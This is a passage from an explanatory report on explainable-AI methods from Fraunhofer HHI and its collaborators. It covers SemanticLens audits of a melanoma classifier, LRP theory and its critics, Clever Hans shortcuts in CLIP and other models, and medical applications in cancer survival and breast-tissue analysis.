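The medical test case was a network trained to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from other skin marks. Doctors use the ABCDE rule for this: asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving (change over time). Dreyer and colleagues turned the rule into a list of visual concepts, such as a ragged border or a blue-white veil, and searched for them with WhyLesionCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on skin images.

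The network had learned several of the medical signs, but it also had neurons for red skin, blue plasters and rulers. Red skin and plasters counted strongly towards "not melanoma", and rulers counted slightly more towards melanoma. Rulers are a known problem in this field. 1E9's *KI außer Kontrolle?*, a German magazine article from September 2026, describes skin cancer systems that mistook harmless marks for melanomas because there was a ruler or pen mark beside them.

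### When the descriptions are unreliable

The reliability of this kind of audit depends on the outside model. A general-purpose CLIP may not recognise a blue-white veil, and a specialised one can rely on wrong reasons too. Labarta and colleagues describe a case where WhyLesionCLIP, the model that described the neurons in the melanoma audit, misjudged a melanoma because someone had written the word "regular" across the picture. This doesn't mean that the audit's labels were wrong, but an audit can inherit such a weakness without anyone noticing.

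Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, are harder to label. If half of a neuron's example images show wheels and the other half show ears, their average lies between the two and may match neither word well. To detect such neurons, Dreyer and colleagues split a neuron's examples into two groups and subtract the similarity between the groups from 1. If the wheels and ears had a similarity of 0, the neuron would score 1, meaning it is highly polysemantic.

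They compared this measure and two others with the judgements of more than 200 people recruited online, and the correlations were above 0.74. Vision transformers had less clear neurons than ResNets, an older design. Identifying polysemantic neurons doesn't make them easier to label. One remedy is a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that re-expresses a layer's activity as a larger number of components, each of which ideally responds to one thing.

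### Removing a wrong reason

Dreyer and colleagues tried correcting the melanoma network by pruning and by retraining, which takes more computation. To prune it, they switched off 40 of the 512 neurons in its second-to-last layer, the ones they had labelled as responding to artefacts. To retrain it, they used the suspect neurons to find and remove training images with artefacts, and pasted artificial artefacts at random onto other images so that a plaster or ruler no longer helped predict the diagnosis.

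Both methods slightly improved accuracy on images without artefacts. Reported accuracy on melanomas rose from 71.4% to 72.8%, so the network still missed more than a quarter of them. Retraining made the network much less sensitive to artefacts, but pruning had little effect. When the researchers gave images a red tint, the pruned network's accuracy on harmless marks still fell by over 20%.

The direction of this error is also odd. The red-skin neurons had counted towards "not melanoma", so a red tint should have helped the network recognise harmless marks, or had no effect once those neurons were off. Perhaps redness also affected the output through unlabelled neurons, or perhaps an artificial tint affects the network differently from naturally red skin. In either case, the audit helped find bad training images but did not identify all the neurons responsible.

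CRP, PCX, SemanticLens and corrections of this kind are the main parts of the framework in Dreyer's dissertation. In his 2025 slides, Samek names language models as the next step.

### Samek's aircraft comparison

In his slides, Samek names three periods of explainable AI, "Understand Prediction", "Understand Model" and "Understand Everything", and places SemanticLens in the last. He explained the goal of this last period to Fraunhofer HHI using the example of an Airbus A340-600, which has over four million parts. He said engineers must understand and document the function and reliability of each part so that the whole aircraft can be checked and trusted, and he wants the same for the neurons in a model.

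This is a reasonable goal, but SemanticLens is still far from it. Engineers can test an aircraft part against a specification written before it was built, but a neuron has only a description, which another AI model supplies afterwards and which may be wrong. Engineers also know that a faulty part is gone once they remove it, whereas the melanoma network kept reacting to redness after the researchers had switched off the neurons labelled for it.

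In the ox test, each spurious concept did little harm alone, and the trouble came mostly from the combination. A catalogue of neurons therefore can't replace tests of the complete model. Aircraft engineers also test whole aircraft for this reason.

Samek also states in his slides that SemanticLens removes the need for a "human in the loop", which is true of the step that describes the neurons but not of the audits. In the audits, people wrote the lists of valid and spurious concepts and inspected the neurons that matched neither list. In the ox example, the researchers found neurons for palm trees and watermarks through this manual inspection.

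### Letting people change the model

In 2022 Samek told BIFOLD, in *I want to move beyond purely ‘Explaining’ AI*, that he used explanations to make models better and more robust. By 2025 he was expecting the field to move from explanations after the fact to interactive tools. In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a guest article for Plattform Lernende Systeme, he suggested that controlling the components of language models could help prevent hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact.

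Labarta and colleagues tested an interactive tool of this kind, though for image models. They added sliders to the SemanticLens website that let a user change how active a component is, a technique called activation steering. The components came from sparse autoencoders. Setting a slider to −1 switches the component off, 0 leaves it unchanged, and 1 doubles its activity.

Eight machine learning researchers and engineers tried it in sessions of about 40 minutes, and seven of them had never used steering. They had to find and correct two faults in CLIP. In one, words written on a picture overrode what the picture showed. In the other, replacing a man with a woman shifted the predicted job towards one of lower status. For each fault, they first saw only the attributions and then got the sliders.

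All eight participants corrected both faults, averaging 2.1 attempts for the first and 1.5 for the second. Seven did so by suppressing suspicious components, while only two tried strengthening the right ones. Six said afterwards that they trusted the explanations because they had seen the model react.

The perfect success rate is less impressive because both faults were easy to see in the pictures and participants had to correct only individual predictions, not the model's behaviour on a whole dataset. One participant corrected the text fault on the fourth attempt without working out what was wrong, so a successful correction doesn't prove that the user understood the problem. Only one of the eight participants understood what the slider did.

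The participants saw some of these limits themselves. Three worried that changing one component would affect others, and three pointed out that correcting one picture doesn't show that the correction works on other pictures. One of them suggested showing a score for the whole model, so that users could judge whether a local correction was worth its effects on everything else.

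## What Montavon and Binder have worked on outside Fraunhofer

### A derivation for the LRP rules

The inventors of LRP chose its original rules mainly because they worked well in practice. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015), Montavon, Bach and colleagues derived similar rules mathematically, from the Taylor expansion. The journal version followed in 2017.

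A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, through a chosen point. Montavon and colleagues choose a root point, an input where the function is zero. Ideally, it resembles the real input but lacks whatever the function detects. For a function that detects buildings, it could be the same photograph with the building blurred out. The relevance of each input feature is its difference from the root point multiplied by the gradient there. If the straight line fits well, these products add up to the function's output.

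A good root point for a whole network is hard to find, so deep Taylor decomposition treats one neuron at a time, from the output back to the pixels. Take the neuron from the earlier LRP example, with activations of 1 and 2, weights of 3 and −1, and an output of 1. Its output is zero at many points, and each choice divides the relevance differently:

| Root point | How to choose it | First input | Second input |
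|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Set all inputs to zero | 3 | −2 |
| (0.7, 2.1) | Take the nearest point with zero output | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| (0.67, 2) | Reduce only the inputs with positive weights | 1 | 0 |

The top row is the basic LRP rule without ε, and the bottom row is the positive-only rule, which the gamma rule approaches as gamma grows. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore shows what each rule compares the input with. Montavon and colleagues also proved that, for networks with a single layer of such neurons and no positive biases, the positive-only rule conserves relevance and never makes it negative.

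The method's main weakness is the choice of root point. In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) proved that if the root points stay fixed under small changes to the input, the method reduces to a form of input × gradient. If the root points can vary with the input, they can be chosen to justify any explanation. The straight-line approximation is also valid only if the network has the same gradient at the root point as at the input. In a small, untrained network, at most 39% of the gamma rule's root points met this condition.

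One untrained network is enough to disprove a general guarantee, but not to measure how often the problem occurs in practice. The criticism undermines the claim that LRP's theory makes it trustworthy, but experiments are needed to determine whether the heatmaps are wrong.

### Explaining models that aren't neural networks

LRP needs layers to pass relevance through, but many methods for finding structure in unlabelled data have none. K-means clustering, for example, represents each group of data points by a centre and assigns every point to the nearest centre. *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks* (Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues, 2019), which Montavon and Samek co-wrote, rewrote k-means as a neural network with exactly the same output.

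Suppose two cluster centres are at 0 and 10 and a data point is at 3. The squared distances are 9 and 49, so the evidence for the first cluster is 49 − 9 = 40. For a data point at any position x, the squares cancel and this difference is 100 − 20x, so a neuron with a weight of −20 and a bias of 100 can compute it. With more clusters, the network has one such neuron for each of the other centres. A second layer takes a softened minimum of their outputs, because a point belongs to a cluster only if it is closer to that cluster's centre than to any other. LRP then runs backwards through both layers to show which inputs put the point in its cluster.

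This requires no retraining, but it can take a lot of computation for kernel k-means, a variant that allows curved boundaries between clusters. In that case, the number of neurons in the first layer grows with the square of the number of examples per cluster.

A related method, BiLRP, explains why a network treats two pictures as similar. To measure similarity, the network turns each picture into a vector, multiplies the matching entries and adds up the products. BiLRP runs LRP on both pictures for every entry and multiplies the results, which gives a score to each pair of regions. It can show, for instance, that two pictures count as similar because both have a caption.

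### Wrong reasons in models trained without labels

BiLRP revealed this fault in CLIP, the picture-and-text model that SemanticLens also relies on. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, examined CLIP, its medical variant PubMedCLIP, and two models trained only on pictures, SimCLR and BarlowTwins. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2025, but the figures here are from the preprint.

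PubMedCLIP rated chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar largely because of writing on the scans. A classifier built on it reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over patients with and without the disease. On scans from the more varied of its two data sources, accuracy was only 75.2%, and the classifier wrongly classified ten of the 25 scans from patients without COVID-19 as positive. That 40% error rate is alarming, but it is imprecise because the sample is so small.

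The researchers also tested the general models on ordinary photographs. They added a logo to every truck picture and kept only fish pictures that also showed people, so that neither feature helped identify the right class.

| Model | Trucks | Trucks with logo | Fish | Fish with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| BarlowTwins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
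| Network trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

Most of these losses are modest, but a fault in a widely used model can spread to everything built on it. BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models* calls such models "a single point of failure". Repairing the shared model itself therefore makes sense. When the researchers removed the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text, accuracy on trucks with logos rose from 80.5% to 85.0%.

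Kauffmann and colleagues blame the training methods more than the data. For example, SimCLR and BarlowTwins learn to match different crops of one picture, and they can often do this using a person in the middle. This is plausible, but CLIP also learned from different pictures than the other two, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effects of training method and data.

The most surprising failure was in factory inspection, where a simple detector looked for defects by comparing pictures of products with pictures of faultless ones. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the pictures, the detector missed 26% of defects instead of 4%. Using LRP, they had found that it relied partly on very fine detail, which the better method smooths away. Blurring all pictures first largely solved the problem. An earlier paper, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020),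 had found that every detector it examined made at least some of its decisions for the wrong reasons.

### Auditing a model or studying nature

Montavon (2025) distinguishes two uses of explanations in the lecture slides *Uncovering Input-Target Associations with Explainable AI*. An auditor wants to know how a model works, so a heatmap that highlights the source tag on a horse picture is a success. The same heatmap is useless to a scientist studying horses, who uses the model only as an instrument to learn how the world works.

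The scientific use is more demanding because the model must also have learned the right thing. Montavon argues that large datasets and powerful networks make this increasingly likely, citing older and newer image classifiers as examples. His own Clever Hans study is a reason for caution, since CLIP still relied on text despite being a powerful model with a huge training set.

His collaborators in cancer research have taken the scientific approach furthest. In *Decoding pan-cancer treatment outcomes using multimodal real-world data and explainable artificial intelligence*, Keyl, Keyl and colleagues (2025) studied 15,726 patients with 38 types of solid tumour at the University Hospital Essen. They trained a neural network to predict survival from 350 variables, including blood tests, other illnesses, genetic data and body composition measured from CT scans. They then used LRP to calculate how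 much each variable raised or lowered each patient's predicted risk.

The network correctly ranked pairs of patients by survival about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Averaged over cancer types, the figure was 75%, against 56% for standard tumour staging and 69% for a conventional statistical model with ten variables. According to LRP, 114 of the network's input variables accounted for 90% of its decisions.

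The researchers also tested 8,294 pairs of variables and found 1,373 in which the effect of one depended on the other. C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation, raised the predicted risk most when the patient had few platelets, the blood cells involved in clotting. Keyl and colleagues say nobody had described this exact interaction before.

They repeated the analysis on 3,288 lung cancer patients in the United States, and the variables' effects correlated strongly with those in Essen (0.9, where 1 is perfect). This is good evidence that the patterns aren't peculiar to one hospital, but not that they are causal. An advanced tumour or an infection can raise CRP and also shorten a patient's life, in which case lowering CRP alone would achieve little. The same relationship would appear in both countries, and a conventional statistical model would find it too.

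High levels of PD-L1, a protein that doctors use to decide who should receive some immunotherapies, lowered the predicted risk. This could be because of the tumour's biology or the treatment these patients received. LRP can't distinguish the two, because it explains the network's prediction, not what would happen if a doctor intervened. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, lists causal misreading as a common failure of these methods. The CRP result therefore needs testing in a clinical study before doctors could use it to guide treatment.

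In another project, Montavon and colleagues used LRP to look for interactions between proteins. Of the 100 strongest they found, 56 were already in Reactome, a database of known biological processes, compared with 42 for GENIE3, a leading alternative. The other 44 found with LRP may be discoveries or mistakes, which can only be determined by experiments.

### Binder's breast cancer study

Binder's main medical project tried to predict where molecules are in a tumour from an ordinary microscope picture. Laboratories can measure thousands of molecules in a tissue sample, but usually only as an average across it. In *Towards computational fluorescence microscopy* (Binder, Bockmayr and colleagues, 2018), Binder, then in Singapore, and researchers at the Charité and elsewhere trained a model to predict these averages from pictures. They then used LRP to trace each prediction back to regions of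 the tissue.

For recognising cells, they had more than 1,000 pictures and over 200,000 individually hand-labelled cells, but for the molecular predictions they had fewer than 600 patients. With so little data, they chose the older bag-of-words classifiers over deep networks.

They tested more than 60,000 molecular features, such as gene activity and protein levels. At the usual 5% threshold, about 3,000 would look predictable by chance, so they used statistical corrections to limit false discoveries. The journal version, *Morphological and molecular breast cancer profiling through explainable machine learning* (Binder, Bockmayr and colleagues, 2021), reports that the approach detects cancer cells robustly.

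The molecular heatmaps need more careful interpretation because they show where the model found visible evidence for a molecule, and the molecule itself could be in neighbouring tissue. To check this, Binder and colleagues compared heatmaps with tissue in which antibodies had stained the protein. This is a much better test than asking a pathologist whether a heatmap looks plausible. According to Bernstein Network's *Making the Role of AI in Medicine Explainable*, the method still needed certification and trials in routine diagnosis.

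### Do LRP heatmaps depend on the model?

The most serious criticism of LRP is that some of its heatmaps hardly depend on what the network has learned. This criticism grew out of a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, where Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the heatmaps before and after. A heatmap that stays the same can't be explaining what the network learned.

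Plain gradients passed the test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back, failed because its heatmaps barely changed even when the whole network was random. The result for input × gradient was ambiguous, since the pattern of positive and negative values broke down almost immediately but the bird's outline remained visible. Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that an edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces similar pictures.

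They did not focus on LRP, but *When Explanations Lie* (2019), which Sixt and Landgraf co-wrote, applied the argument to it. The problem is the positive-only rule. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes two thirds of its relevance straight down and one third across. If all the relevance starts at the first neuron, the split is 0.67 to 0.33 after one layer and 0.502 to 0.498 after five. Starting at the second neuron gives almost the same result after five layers, so the heatmap contains hardly any information about where the relevance came from. The same happens in real networks if all the shares are positive, and the heatmaps for "cat" and "dog" become nearly identical.

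Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the test itself is misleading. Montavon, Lapuschkin and Samek were among the co-authors, and the paper appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2023. The researchers began by observing that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did poorly on the randomisation test, yet clearly beat gradient methods in a test that blurred the regions each method marked as important and measured how far the network's score fell.

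They gave two reasons for this. The first is that noise improves a method's score. The test measures how similar two heatmaps are, and two unrelated random patterns are about as dissimilar as possible, so a method that produced random dots regardless of the network would get an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which gives them an unfair advantage.

The other reason is that randomising the upper layers doesn't erase everything. If the intact lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no change above them can make it relevant. Strongly active neurons also tend to remain influential. Binder and colleagues proved that if one group of neurons is ten times as active as another of equal size, and the more active group's total contribution is positive, the chance that random weights let the less active group contribute more is about 3%. Some networks also have connections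 that bypass the randomised layers. In ResNet-34, which has such connections, the scores before and after randomising a layer were clearly correlated, so an accurate heatmap should have stayed partly the same.

Binder and colleagues argue only against using the test to rank methods, and their arguments are convincing. They accept that the test still works as a yes-or-no check of whether randomisation affects a heatmap at all. They also concede that blurring tests are imperfect.

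The reply doesn't answer the objection to the positive-only rule, because the objection follows from the arithmetic, however similarity is measured. Good results in blurring tests don't answer it either, because many test photographs have one main object, and a heatmap that merely outlined that object would do fairly well without explaining why the network produced one label rather than another.

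Newer combinations of LRP rules reduce the problem by using the positive-only rule in just some of the layers. Sixt and Landgraf accept that these heatmaps change with the label, but say they remain insensitive to the later convolutional layers, which detect larger patterns. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) still treats insensitivity to weights as a problem for several methods in this family. Anyone using LRP on images should therefore check that the heatmap changes when it explains a different label. The best-known LRP finding, that the horse classifier relied on a source tag, doesn't depend on this dispute, because Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed it by cutting out the tag.

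### Current programmes and ties to HHI

Montavon has continued to work with HHI, mainly on methods. Samek co-wrote the clustering paper and the Clever Hans study, and he and Lapuschkin worked with Montavon on a 2025 paper about explaining why a model is uncertain. The method trains several models and attributes their disagreement to the inputs. The researchers applied it to electricity prices during Storm Sabine in February 2020 and found that prices were especially uncertain when little demand was left for conventional power stations.

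Montavon's medical papers have other co-authors. The 2025 cancer study lists nobody from HHI, and neither Samek nor Lapuschkin appears on the four papers from May to July 2026 in BIFOLD's profile of him. Three of these are medical: one extends the cancer work to patients' entire treatment histories, one predicts cancer outcomes from doctors' notes, and one predicts complications in people with a narrowed aorta. The fourth proposes a common framework for relevance inside neural networks, so he doesn't work on methods only with HHI. He planned to continue the collaboration with HHI at the Charité, and four papers are too few to conclude that it has ended. According to BIFOLD, he also plans to use AI there to map how genes regulate one another.

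Binder's breast cancer preprint has no HHI authors, but he wrote the reply on randomisation tests with three HHI researchers while he held posts in Singapore and Oslo.

At Leipzig, Binder wants to explain multimodal models, which are hard to interpret because they compress different kinds of input and mix them in complicated ways. *Explaining the Black Box* names household robots and drones that detect invasive insects as possible applications. Binder expects such models to learn shortcuts that people can't perceive. If he is right, people will miss some of these shortcuts when they look for Clever Hans effects in the usual way, by checking heatmaps for anything odd.
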